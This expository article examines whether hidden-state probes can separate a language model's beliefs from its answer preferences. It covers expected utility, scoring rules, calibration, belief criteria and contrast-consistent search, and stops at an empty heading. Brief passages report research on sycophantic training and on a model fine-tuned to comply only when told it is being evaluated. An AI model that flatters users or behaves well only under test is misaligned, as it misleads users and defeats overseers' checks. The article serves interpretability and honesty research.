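# Hidden-State Probes as Evidence for Separating a Language Model's Credences from Its Output Preferences

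## Why a model's answers do not separate its beliefs from its preferences

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the surrounding software picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. When someone asks the model whether a claim is true, its answer may not simply report what the model believes, because it also depends on tendencies that have little to do with the facts. For example, training may have made the model favour agreement with the user, caution, or refusal.

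A credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a claim. An output preference is whatever makes a model favour one answer over another apart from how likely it takes the claim to be true. A model's answers alone cannot separate the two, so researchers have tried to measure credence directly by fitting small classifiers, known as linear probes, to the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. It is disputed whether these probes measure credence or only something correlated with it.

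*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of why the distinction between beliefs and preferences matters. A model that advises on patients fails to ask a follow-up question. It may hold an overconfident belief about the diagnosis, or its training may have given it a preference against bothering the user. The transcript looks the same in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes.

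### Expected utility and the tie

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes an agent with credences and with utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the state of the world that leads to that outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the option with the highest sum. This is an "as-if" description, meaning that the agent's choices must fit the calculation, whether or not anything in the agent performs it.

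Take a claim that is either true (state 1) or false (state 0). Write m for the credence that it is true. An option f leads to outcome f1 if the claim is true and f0 if it is false. Its expected utility is

V(f) = m·u1(f1) + (1−m)·u0(f0).

There are two utility functions, u1 and u0, because an agent may value the same outcome differently depending on whether the claim is true. Economists call this state-dependent utility. If we replace m with any other credence m' between 0 and 1, multiply u1 by m/m', and multiply u0 by (1−m)/(1−m'), the new credence cancels in each term and V(f) stays the same for every option f. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) sets out this two-state version. Because of this credence-utility tie, someone who observed every choice the agent would ever make among such options still could not tell whether its credence was m or m'.

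The table gives two models that would both answer "no" to the same yes/no question. A "gain" is how much better an answer is than the alternative when that answer is right.

| | Credence that "yes" is right | Gain for a right "yes" | Gain for a right "no" | Value of "yes" relative to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical model | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Cautious model | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

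The sceptical model answers "no" because it assigns the claim a low probability, while the cautious model assigns it a high probability but still answers "no" because it values a correct "no" sixteen times as much as a correct "yes".

Raising the reward for a right "yes" does not distinguish the sceptical model from the cautious one. If the reward is multiplied by k, the difference becomes 0.2k − 0.8 for the sceptical model. For the cautious model it becomes 0.8 × 0.25k − 0.8, which is also 0.2k − 0.8. Both models therefore switch to "yes" when k passes 4.

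Asking more questions does not by itself separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. An agent with credence m in a claim answers "yes" whenever its odds, m/(1−m), exceed the ratio of the gain for a right "no" to the gain for a right "yes". If both the odds and this ratio were sixteen times higher on every question in a thousand-question test, all thousand answers would stay the same. One could rule out the inflated credences by assuming that the model is well calibrated, so that its credences match how often claims turn out true. But the model may not be well calibrated, and this is one of the things a measurement of credence is supposed to check.

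Random variation in the answers does not help separate beliefs from preferences either. In the standard model of noisy choice, the probability of "yes" depends only on the difference in expected utility, so every row of the table with a difference of −0.6 gives the same frequency of "yes", about 35% at one common noise setting.

With realistic amounts of data, credences and utilities can be hard to separate even without an exact tie. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) simulates agents with credences over states, one utility for each consequence, and a sensitivity parameter that runs from random choice at zero towards strict maximisation. Each consequence has the same utility in every state, which rules out the rescaling described above. The simulated choices gave a precise estimate of sensitivity but hardly narrowed the estimates of credences and utilities,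 because changes in one could compensate for changes in the other. Adding choices between lotteries with stated probabilities determines the utilities in principle, but it narrowed their intervals by under 1% when the number of choices stayed the same. Helzner also applied the method to the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and accordingly made claims about changes in their sensitivity but not about their beliefs.

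### The assumption that breaks the tie

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. A dollar is then worth the same whether the claim is true or false, so u1 and u0 are the same function and only one credence fits the choices. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory underlies most later work on subjective probability, knew that a lot depended on this assumption. In a letter to Robert Aumann about the problem, he wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

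*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) puts numbers on the usual illustration, which also comes from their correspondence. A man is paralysed and may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her in both states, her indifference would imply a credence of 0.90 in his recovery. But she values money much more if he recovers, because they can then spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a credence of 0.10.

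Watching more of her choices can only partly test the assumption that her utility is state-independent. Her choices can show that no state-independent utility fits, for instance if she seeks risk with money when her husband is healthy and is neutral about risk when he is not. But if a state-independent utility does fit, her choices cannot show that it is the right one, because infinitely many state-dependent utilities fit just as well. In the insurance example, a state-independent utility fits but gives the wrong credence if her actual credence is 0.10. As Tsakas puts it, having no stakes in the state is a fact about preferences over states, and bets never offer a choice between states.

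Every pair of credences and utilities in the tie predicts the same choices, so any of them can be used to predict the wife's next insurance decision. Some theorists reply that the tie does not matter, but it does matter to someone who wants to know the belief itself. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor wants to use the expert's belief in her own decision and does not care whether the expert will buy a house. Someone who asks a language model about a diagnosis is in the same position.

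Richer data can help separate beliefs from preferences, but doing so still requires assumptions. Tsakas's method adds a second uncertain event in which the agent has no stake once the state is known. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she does not care which pill he took. Her bets about the pill, made conditional on whether he recovers, therefore reveal her conditional beliefs. Suppose her probability that he got the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he does not. These average to the known 0.50 only if his overall probability of recovery is 0.25. Bayes' rule then gives a 0.10 chance of recovery on the placebo, which is her belief about his recovery without the trial. The method replaces an implausible assumption about stakes with a plausible one, but it still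 relies on bets that the agent takes seriously.

An observer who knows that the wife's credence is 0.10 can also infer from her choices that the relative value of money in the two states is 81 to 1. Measuring credence independently of choices would therefore make it possible to infer utilities as well, and some researchers propose using probes for this measurement.

### Why a language model is a poor candidate for the assumption

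State-independence is a reasonable assumption for a person betting small sums on the weather, but a language model's answering habits come from its training. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of this training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of existing text, then refine it, typically by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they rate highly. The paper describes the effect of the second phase, in part, as getting better at "telling users what they want to hear".

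Suppose a model gains 1 for a right answer, and training adds a bonus b for saying "yes" to a user who hopes for a "yes", whether or not it is true. Saying "yes" then beats saying "no" by 1 + b when "yes" is right, but "no" beats "yes" by only 1 − b when "no" is right. The bonus makes the gains unequal, which the classical assumption rules out. If b = 0.7 and the model's credence in "yes" is 0.2, the expected gain from "yes" is higher by 0.2 × 1.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.10. An observer who could somehow measure that difference, and who assumed equal gains of 1, would infer a credence of 0.55.

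Refusal and role-play work the same way. A model trained to avoid giving dangerous instructions may deny that a procedure works even when it has a high credence that it does. A model told to play a flat-earther gains from giving false answers about the shape of the earth and true answers about most other things, so whether it gains from a true answer depends on the claim, even within a single conversation.

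Grading practices add another output preference, for guessing over abstaining. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.05) than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and scoring responses so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above that threshold. Until graders do this, a confident answer may reflect either a high credence or a learned habit of guessing.

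Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding honest answers cannot guarantee that a model will say what it believes. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather, and developers check its answers against reports of temperature, rain and wind. They cannot check an answer about sunshine because the reports omit it. One model could learn to give its own best guess about the sunshine, and another to give whatever answer its evaluators would rate as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both models receive the same reward. The paper proves that no training strategy is certain to produce an honest agent if its feedback depends only on behaviour. The theorem does not establish how often real training fails to do so.

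Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes a related argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, finite tests can narrow its possible policies to a class that all behave well under test, but cannot single out one member. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt announced an evaluation and diverge when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. This shows that ordinary training can produce such behaviour, but it is little evidence of how common the behaviour is, because the model was trained to do it. Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling such policies apart would require information beyond inputs and outputs.

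### Bets and scoring rules

The usual way to get an honest credence from a person is to pay for accuracy. In Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the Brier score, a forecaster who announces x receives $1 − (1−x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. A forecaster with credence m who only wants the most money does best to announce x = m, because that maximizes the expected payment. Any payment scheme with this property is a proper scoring rule.

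The peak moves once money is worth different amounts in the two states. If a dollar is worth w1 when the claim is true and w0 when it is false, the best announcement is

x = m·w1 / (m·w1 + (1−m)·w0).

With its credence of 0.8 and weights of 0.25 and 4, the cautious model does best under a scoring rule by announcing 0.2, the same number that the sceptical model reports honestly. The scoring rule therefore does not distinguish the two models either. Tsakas explains that announcing a number under a scoring rule means choosing an option from a menu, and choices from this kind of menu cannot separate credence from utility. The same is true of most of the more sophisticated methods in the economics literature, including schemes that pay in lottery tickets to cancel out attitudes to risk.

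A more basic difficulty is that language models cannot receive the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that it is unclear whether they would care about it if they could. Yamin and colleagues say that any specific utility assumption for a language model is hard to justify, and that credible incentives are difficult to create in a simulation.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the stakes stated in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer a penalty between 0.1 and 100. With a penalty of λ, answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1+λ), which is 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models still answered nearly every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence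 of 0.67. At penalties of 10 and above, its average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. Abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below that threshold for each penalty would have raised the score to −0.09.

The models' persistent answering again fits two explanations. They may give the penalty no weight, or their credence in their answers may be far higher than the confidence they state. The answering alone therefore does not show that the models knew better and failed to act on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the internal probability may agree better with the decision than with the stated confidence.

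The finding also does not extend to every model and task. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that the most capable models they tested followed stated thresholds, penalties for errors and betting odds closely enough that a single number inferred for each case predicted their decisions well. However, the stakes an experimenter states are only part of a model's utility, which also includes whatever training contributed.

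An experiment with play money gave similar results. In the pilot for *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models forecast whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly, and bet a fictional currency on those forecasts. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time and small bets were much less reliable, so bet size carried information about confidence. Betting improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Bet size can help in deciding which forecasts to trust, but inferring the credence behind a bet still requires knowing how much the model values a coin in each outcome.

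An experimenter can't safely assume that outcomes a model ranks highly would work as rewards in a scoring rule in place of money. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such outcomes would motivate seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy. Then they asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after the models were simply told to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize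 it. These were all writing tasks, and models might respond differently when making forecasts.

Developers can also use a proper scoring rule as a reward during training, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. Training uses the score to adjust the model's parameters, so the method does not depend on whether the model wants a payment. However, it shapes the model's stated confidence, which is still an output.

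The remaining option is to treat a model's stated probability as its credence. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this in medical diagnosis tasks, where a model may declare a patient ill or healthy, or defer. It uses the stated probabilities to infer an implicit utility from the model's decisions, and the results changed little when the probability was asked for in other ways. This inference is legitimate if the stated probability is the model's credence.

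Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of that condition that assume no particular utility. If a stated probability summarises all the information the model has about a patient, its decision should add no information about the patient beyond that probability. The chance of each decision should also shift systematically as the stated probability rises. Across four clinical settings the decisions did carry extra information, so the stated probabilities were imperfect summaries, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Passing both tests would not establish how high the model's credences are, because the tests use the stated probabilities only to group and order the cases. A model whose credences were all a steadily inflated version of its stated probabilities would also pass. If utility could vary freely with the details of each case, any behaviour would count as rational, so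 Yamin and colleagues stipulate that it cannot, and that whatever predicts the truth belongs to belief.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

Experimenters can inspect a language model's entire computation, which they cannot do with a person. A model turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation, and in current models it has thousands of entries. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's vector at the last layer, so anything that influences the answer must do so through that vector.

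A linear probe is a classifier, separate from the model, whose only input is a hidden state h, not the prompt. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, w·h + b, and a standard function converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If hidden states had only two entries, each statement would be a point on a plane, and the weights w would be an arrow. If true statements lie further in the arrow's direction than false ones, the arrow is a truth direction.

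Researchers find the weights in one of two ways. In supervised fitting, they collect statements whose truth they know, record the hidden states, and adjust the weights until the score predicts the truth labels. They then check the probe on statements held back from the fitting. Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels bring in outside information, which complicates reading the result as the model's own belief. A probe fitted to these labels may predict the truth even where the model's belief is wrong. In unsupervised fitting, researchers use no truth labels. They search for weights that satisfy a condition credences ought to meet, usually that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Properties other than truth may also meet this condition.

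The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

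AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five were squeezed into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without changing their order, the AUROC would still be 0.83. Multiplying the odds on every question by sixteen also preserves their order, so the sceptical and the cautious model would rank a thousand claims identically, and a probe could reach the same AUROC on both. To tell the two models apart, the probe's score must match the actual credence, 0.2 or 0.8, which AUROC does not measure.

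## What a hidden-state reading must establish

The argument for using probes to break the credence-utility tie has three steps:

1. A probe reads the model's credence in a claim from a hidden state.
2. The model relies on that credence when it chooses an answer.
3. With the credence held fixed, the model's choices determine its relative utilities.

Step 3 is arithmetic, but Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims that can fail separately. A probe may measure something other than credence, or it may measure a credence that does not affect the answer.

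### From a reading to a utility

In the earlier example, the sceptical model and the cautious model both switch from "no" to "yes" once the reward for a right "yes" reaches four times its original size. At that point the two answers have the same expected utility. For a model with credence m, it follows that

(gain for a right "no") ÷ (gain for a right "yes") = 4 · m/(1−m).

A reading of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1, which describes the sceptical model. A reading of 0.8 gives a ratio of 16, meaning a correct "no" is worth 16 times as much as a correct "yes", which describes the cautious model. A reading of 0.9 gives a ratio of 36. The ratio depends on the odds, which rise steeply near certainty, so a small error in a high reading produces a large error in the inferred utility.

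| Probe reading | Inferred ratio | Range if the reading is off by 0.04 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 3.4 to 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 13 to 21 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 25 to 63 |
| 0.95 | 76 | 40 to 396 |

Tsakas proves a general version of step 3. Once an agent's belief is known, its choices determine the relative size of all its gains and losses, but not how much it values each state overall, because adding the same amount to every outcome in one state doesn't change any of its choices. A probe could therefore help show that a model values a right "no" sixteen times as much as a right "yes", but not whether the model would prefer the claim to be true.

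An experiment with abstention illustrates the inference. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the recorded probability, after some rescaling, was about 0.77. If that number is the model's credence, its choices imply that, relative to abstaining, a wrong answer is about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good (0.77/0.23). If its credence at that point is instead 0.9, the ratio is 9. The prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so the ratio would reflect the instructions as well as the model's training.

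New evidence offers a partial check on a probe, because in Tsakas's framework it changes an agent's beliefs but not its tastes. Suppose that evidence raises the cautious model's credence from 0.8 to 0.9. The model should now switch to "yes" when the reward reaches about 1.8 times its original size, and probe readings before and after the evidence should both give a ratio of 16. If the ratios differ, either the probe is wrong or the evidence also changed the model's tastes. But a probe that always doubles the true odds would still pass this check, because it would give a ratio of 32 both times.

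### Ranking, calibration and credence

Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe with a perfect AUROC may still give scores far from the model's credences. Any error in the odds computed from those scores will then cause an equally large error in the inferred utilities.

The rescaling in the abstention experiment shows how large the effect can be. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's raw scores for the options by 4.1, which they chose to make the resulting probabilities match how often the model was right. If only two options had any appreciable probability, undoing this step would turn 0.77 into about 0.99 and raise the implied penalty for a wrong answer from 3.3 to about 140 times the gain for a right one.

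Calibration compares a probe's scores with outcomes in the world, so a well-calibrated probe need not match the model's credences. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether each forecast from a model trained to forecast news events would turn out right. The probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, while the probe's scores stayed close to the actual success rate. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and success rate, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence.

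Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when stating it. The results would fit equally well if the model had a credence of 0.93 in those forecasts and reported it accurately, while the probe had learned from the labels that such forecasts come true about 70% of the time. The odds for 0.93 are 5.7 times the odds for 0.70, so any utility ratio inferred from them would differ by the same factor.

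Researchers usually fit a supervised probe by minimizing log loss, which is smallest when the score for a given hidden state equals the share of true statements among all statements with that hidden state. The probe thus estimates the chance that a statement is true given the hidden state, which can differ from the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a group of popular misconceptions, and its hidden states distinguish this group from other statements. If only one in ten of them is true, the best-fitting score is 0.1, even though the model's credence in each is 0.9.

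The score also depends on the proportion of true statements in the fitting data. Suppose a probe fitted on equal numbers of true and false statements gives a claim a score of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the researchers had used sixteen false statements for every true one, drawn from the same kinds of statement, the best-fitting score would have been 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. In a linear probe, only the constant b needs to change, so the truth direction w and the AUROC stay the same. The researchers' choice of dataset therefore determines whether the score fits the cautious model or the sceptical one.

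Some recent work nevertheless treats a calibrated score as the model's belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and calibrates their probabilities on separate data. It then counts any statement that the probe classifies as true as one of the model's beliefs, even if it is false. This allows for false beliefs but does not distinguish them from the probe's mistakes.

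Researchers could instead compare a probe with a credence defined from the model's own outputs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose such a definition in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). They ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, and divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. If the model agrees with probability 0.3, disagrees with probability 0.1 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. The division removes the effect of evasive answers, but not the effect of a trained habit of agreeing. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers only revealed belief and would not work for a model that can lie. A probe fitted to match this credence would therefore reflect the output preferences that probes are meant to remove.

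### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Neither a high AUROC nor good calibration makes a score a credence, so researchers need other grounds for calling it one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a different degree, and the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

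Accuracy means that the beliefs a probe decodes from the hidden states are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Decoded credences should do well under a proper scoring rule. Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models succeed at their tasks, and false beliefs would not explain much success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but does not assume the same about monetary policy.

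Accuracy alone is too weak a test of a probe because researchers can check it only on settled claims, where other properties coincide with truth. For example, being accepted by scientists, or being true and easy to verify online, may match truth on every statement in a dataset. When two properties agree on all the data used to fit a probe, which is called aliasing, the fit cannot show which one the probe measures. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed using accuracy alone. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negations.

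Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another. If a claim scores 0.8, its negation should score 0.2. Rewording a claim should not change its score, and the same method should work on combinations such as "A and B". Otherwise it is hard to say what the model's view is. Researchers can test coherence on claims whose truth they don't know, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even". But many things besides the model's beliefs are coherent, such as what is true in some imaginary world, and proofs about unsupervised probes make this weakness precise.

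Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. This matters in practice because probes are most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows, and a reading there is worth little unless the method carries over from questions with known answers. We would also expect uniformity if the model has a single representation of truth. A model could instead track truth differently in different subjects, but then no single probe would read its beliefs.

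Use means that the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to work out what to say. In most theories of belief, beliefs guide action, and a state that never affected the output could not explain it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state during processing. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

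The requirements differ in how much they help to separate credence from utility. A coherence test detects a general leaning towards "yes". If such a leaning multiplies the odds in every score by sixteen, a claim with credence 0.2 scores 0.8, and its negation, with credence 0.8, scores about 0.98. These scores add up to far more than 1, so the probe fails. However, a preference for one side of the question, such as the answer the user hopes for, raises that side's score and lowers the other's. If it favours the claim and shifts the odds by the same factor, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1, and the probe passes. In general, coherence cannot break the tie between rival credences because they are all coherent.

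Testing a probe's accuracy rules out some distortions, because a proper scoring rule penalises inflated or deflated odds. But the penalty is small on settled facts. If a model has a credence of 0.999 in a well-known truth, dividing the odds by sixteen lowers the probe's score only to 0.984. The penalty is larger on uncertain claims, but even there, accurate scores may differ from the model's credences, because those credences may be inaccurate.

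Uniformity matters because researchers need to extend a reading from questions where the model's output preferences are unlikely to distort its answer to questions where they may. Uniformity does not help if the same output preference affects the scores in every subject.

The requirement of use bears most directly on the argument, since step 2 depends on it. An intervention that changes the answer is not enough to establish use, because pushing a hidden state along a direction that stood for "answer no" would also change the answer. A more informative test is whether the change carries over to other decisions that depend on the same fact. A lower credence that umbrellas keep people dry should affect advice about what to pack, while a leaning towards "no" should not. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are hard to design in general. An honest model and a deceptive model would both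 do better with true beliefs but would act on them differently, and nobody understands language models well enough to say in advance what the output should be.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A hidden state can carry information that the model does not believe or use. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, from which a person can learn about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it. A successful probe shows that someone with the right labels can extract the truth from a hidden state, but not that the model's later layers do so.

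Kumaran and colleagues tested directly whether Gemma 3 27B, an open model, uses information in its hidden states. They averaged the hidden states from 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average from 25 questions on which it favoured an answer only slightly. Adding this difference to the hidden states on new questions cut the abstention rate to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%, so the model clearly uses whatever information this direction carries.

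The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction carries only credence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may also carry willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. But their measure of the shift includes the fall in the probability of abstaining, which is an output and could reflect a preference.

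The same study suggests that the signal that best tracks the truth need not be the one that drives a model's choices, which is a reason not to choose a probe only by how well it predicts the truth. The researchers also asked each of four models to rate its confidence in its earlier answer. These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, yet they improved predictions of abstention in all four models. In Gemma, the hidden states' other information about correctness did not help predict abstention after accounting for both kinds of confidence (AUROC 0.51). This is not a strong test, because the hidden states carried little information about correctness to begin with (0.59).

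The timing of a reading matters too. In another part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. Answer probabilities recorded before this instruction, combined with the threshold, predicted whether the model abstained, as one would expect if the model compared the two. Answer probabilities computed under the instruction already reflected the threshold, so someone who took them for credences would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly affected the choice. A hidden state close to the output could mislead in the same way, because it has to carry the answer the model is about to give.

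### States created by the question

Asking a model what it believes adds text to its input, which changes its hidden states. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made that choice.

His main example is a guessing game. A researcher tells a model to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE", then later asks which option it chose, and the model names one. If the input up to that question is the same in every run, so are the hidden states. If the named option still varies between runs, the model cannot have chosen it before the question, and the variation must come from the random sampling of tokens in the final answer. The model could still have had a fixed leaning towards one option, since that would be the same in every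 run.

Shkolnikov ran the game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When he only told them to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability, so they could keep to a choice once one had been made.

Shkolnikov uses this result to criticise a study by Luo and colleagues, who stopped a similar game at different points and asked the model what it had chosen. They treated the answers as the model's internal belief, and so took changes in the answers as changes in belief. In Shkolnikov's version, the answers drifted in much the same way when no choice existed, and almost never when the prompt had supplied one. The drift may therefore have come from asking a new question in a new context each time. Because the prompt stated the choice in words, the experiment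 does not show how well a model would keep a choice it had made without writing it down.

Shkolnikov does not deny that language models have belief-like states, and he cites work on hidden states as the kind of evidence that could reveal them. But researchers can make the same mistake with a probe. Many read hidden states after a prompt such as "Is the following statement true?". The reading may be a good measure of the credence behind the model's answer to that prompt, but it is much weaker evidence about an earlier answer, because the model had not yet been asked to assess the statement and may not have computed a credence in it.

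In the medical example, someone wants to know whether the model skipped the follow-up question because it was overconfident about the diagnosis. A probe applied after asking "How likely is this diagnosis?" reads a state partly produced by that question, in a context that already contains the model's advice. To learn the credence behind the advice, researchers would have to read the hidden states from just before the model gave it. The probe would then have to work mid-consultation, although researchers usually fit such probes on short, separate statements.

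## Unsupervised truth directions

Probes fitted to a model's own answers also reflect its output preferences, and probes fitted to truth labels can miss its false beliefs. An unsupervised probe is not trained to reproduce either the model's answers or human labels.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed searching the hidden states for a direction whose scores obey the laws of probability. The paper argued that few other features in a language model are likely to share truth's logical structure, so a search for that structure should find truth. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies mainly on the law that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. CCS needs no labels, so researchers could in principle use it on questions that no human can answer.

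### How contrast-consistent search works

Researchers turn yes/no questions into contrast pairs. Each pair is two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token of each.

The two hidden states come from texts that differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the final word, the researchers average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, the hidden states no longer form separate "Yes" and "No" clusters.

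A linear probe then gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Write p₊ for the score of the "Yes" text and p₋ for the score of the "No" text. The loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a score of 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term, which is zero only when one of the scores is 0. The probe's final probability for "yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋.

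For example, if the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The final estimate is 0.85. The table compares this with other possible scores for the same pair.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
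| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row corresponds to the cautious model, with a credence of 0.8, and the third to the sceptical model, with a credence of 0.2. They have the same loss because the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the direction turns every score p into 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged if the scores in each pair add up to 1. When Burns and colleagues evaluated the method, they tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one.

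They also describe a way to determine the probe's sign without labels. If two statements, A and B, fall on opposite sides of the probe, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false. The side where "A and B" falls is therefore the false side, provided that the model can handle such combinations.

The confidence term creates a separate problem for measuring credence, because it penalises uncertain scores. If a model's credence in a claim is 0.5, a probe that scores the claim and its negation 0.5 each has a loss of 0.25, while one that scores them 1 and 0, in either order, has a loss of 0. Larger weights can also lower the loss by making the scores more extreme. Suppose that a probe's constant b is zero and it scores a pair 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling its weights squares the odds, from 4 to 16, so the scores become 0.94 and 0.06 and the loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.003. If this holds for every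 pair, larger weights always give a smaller loss, and how extreme the scores are depends on when training stops. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

### What the first experiments found

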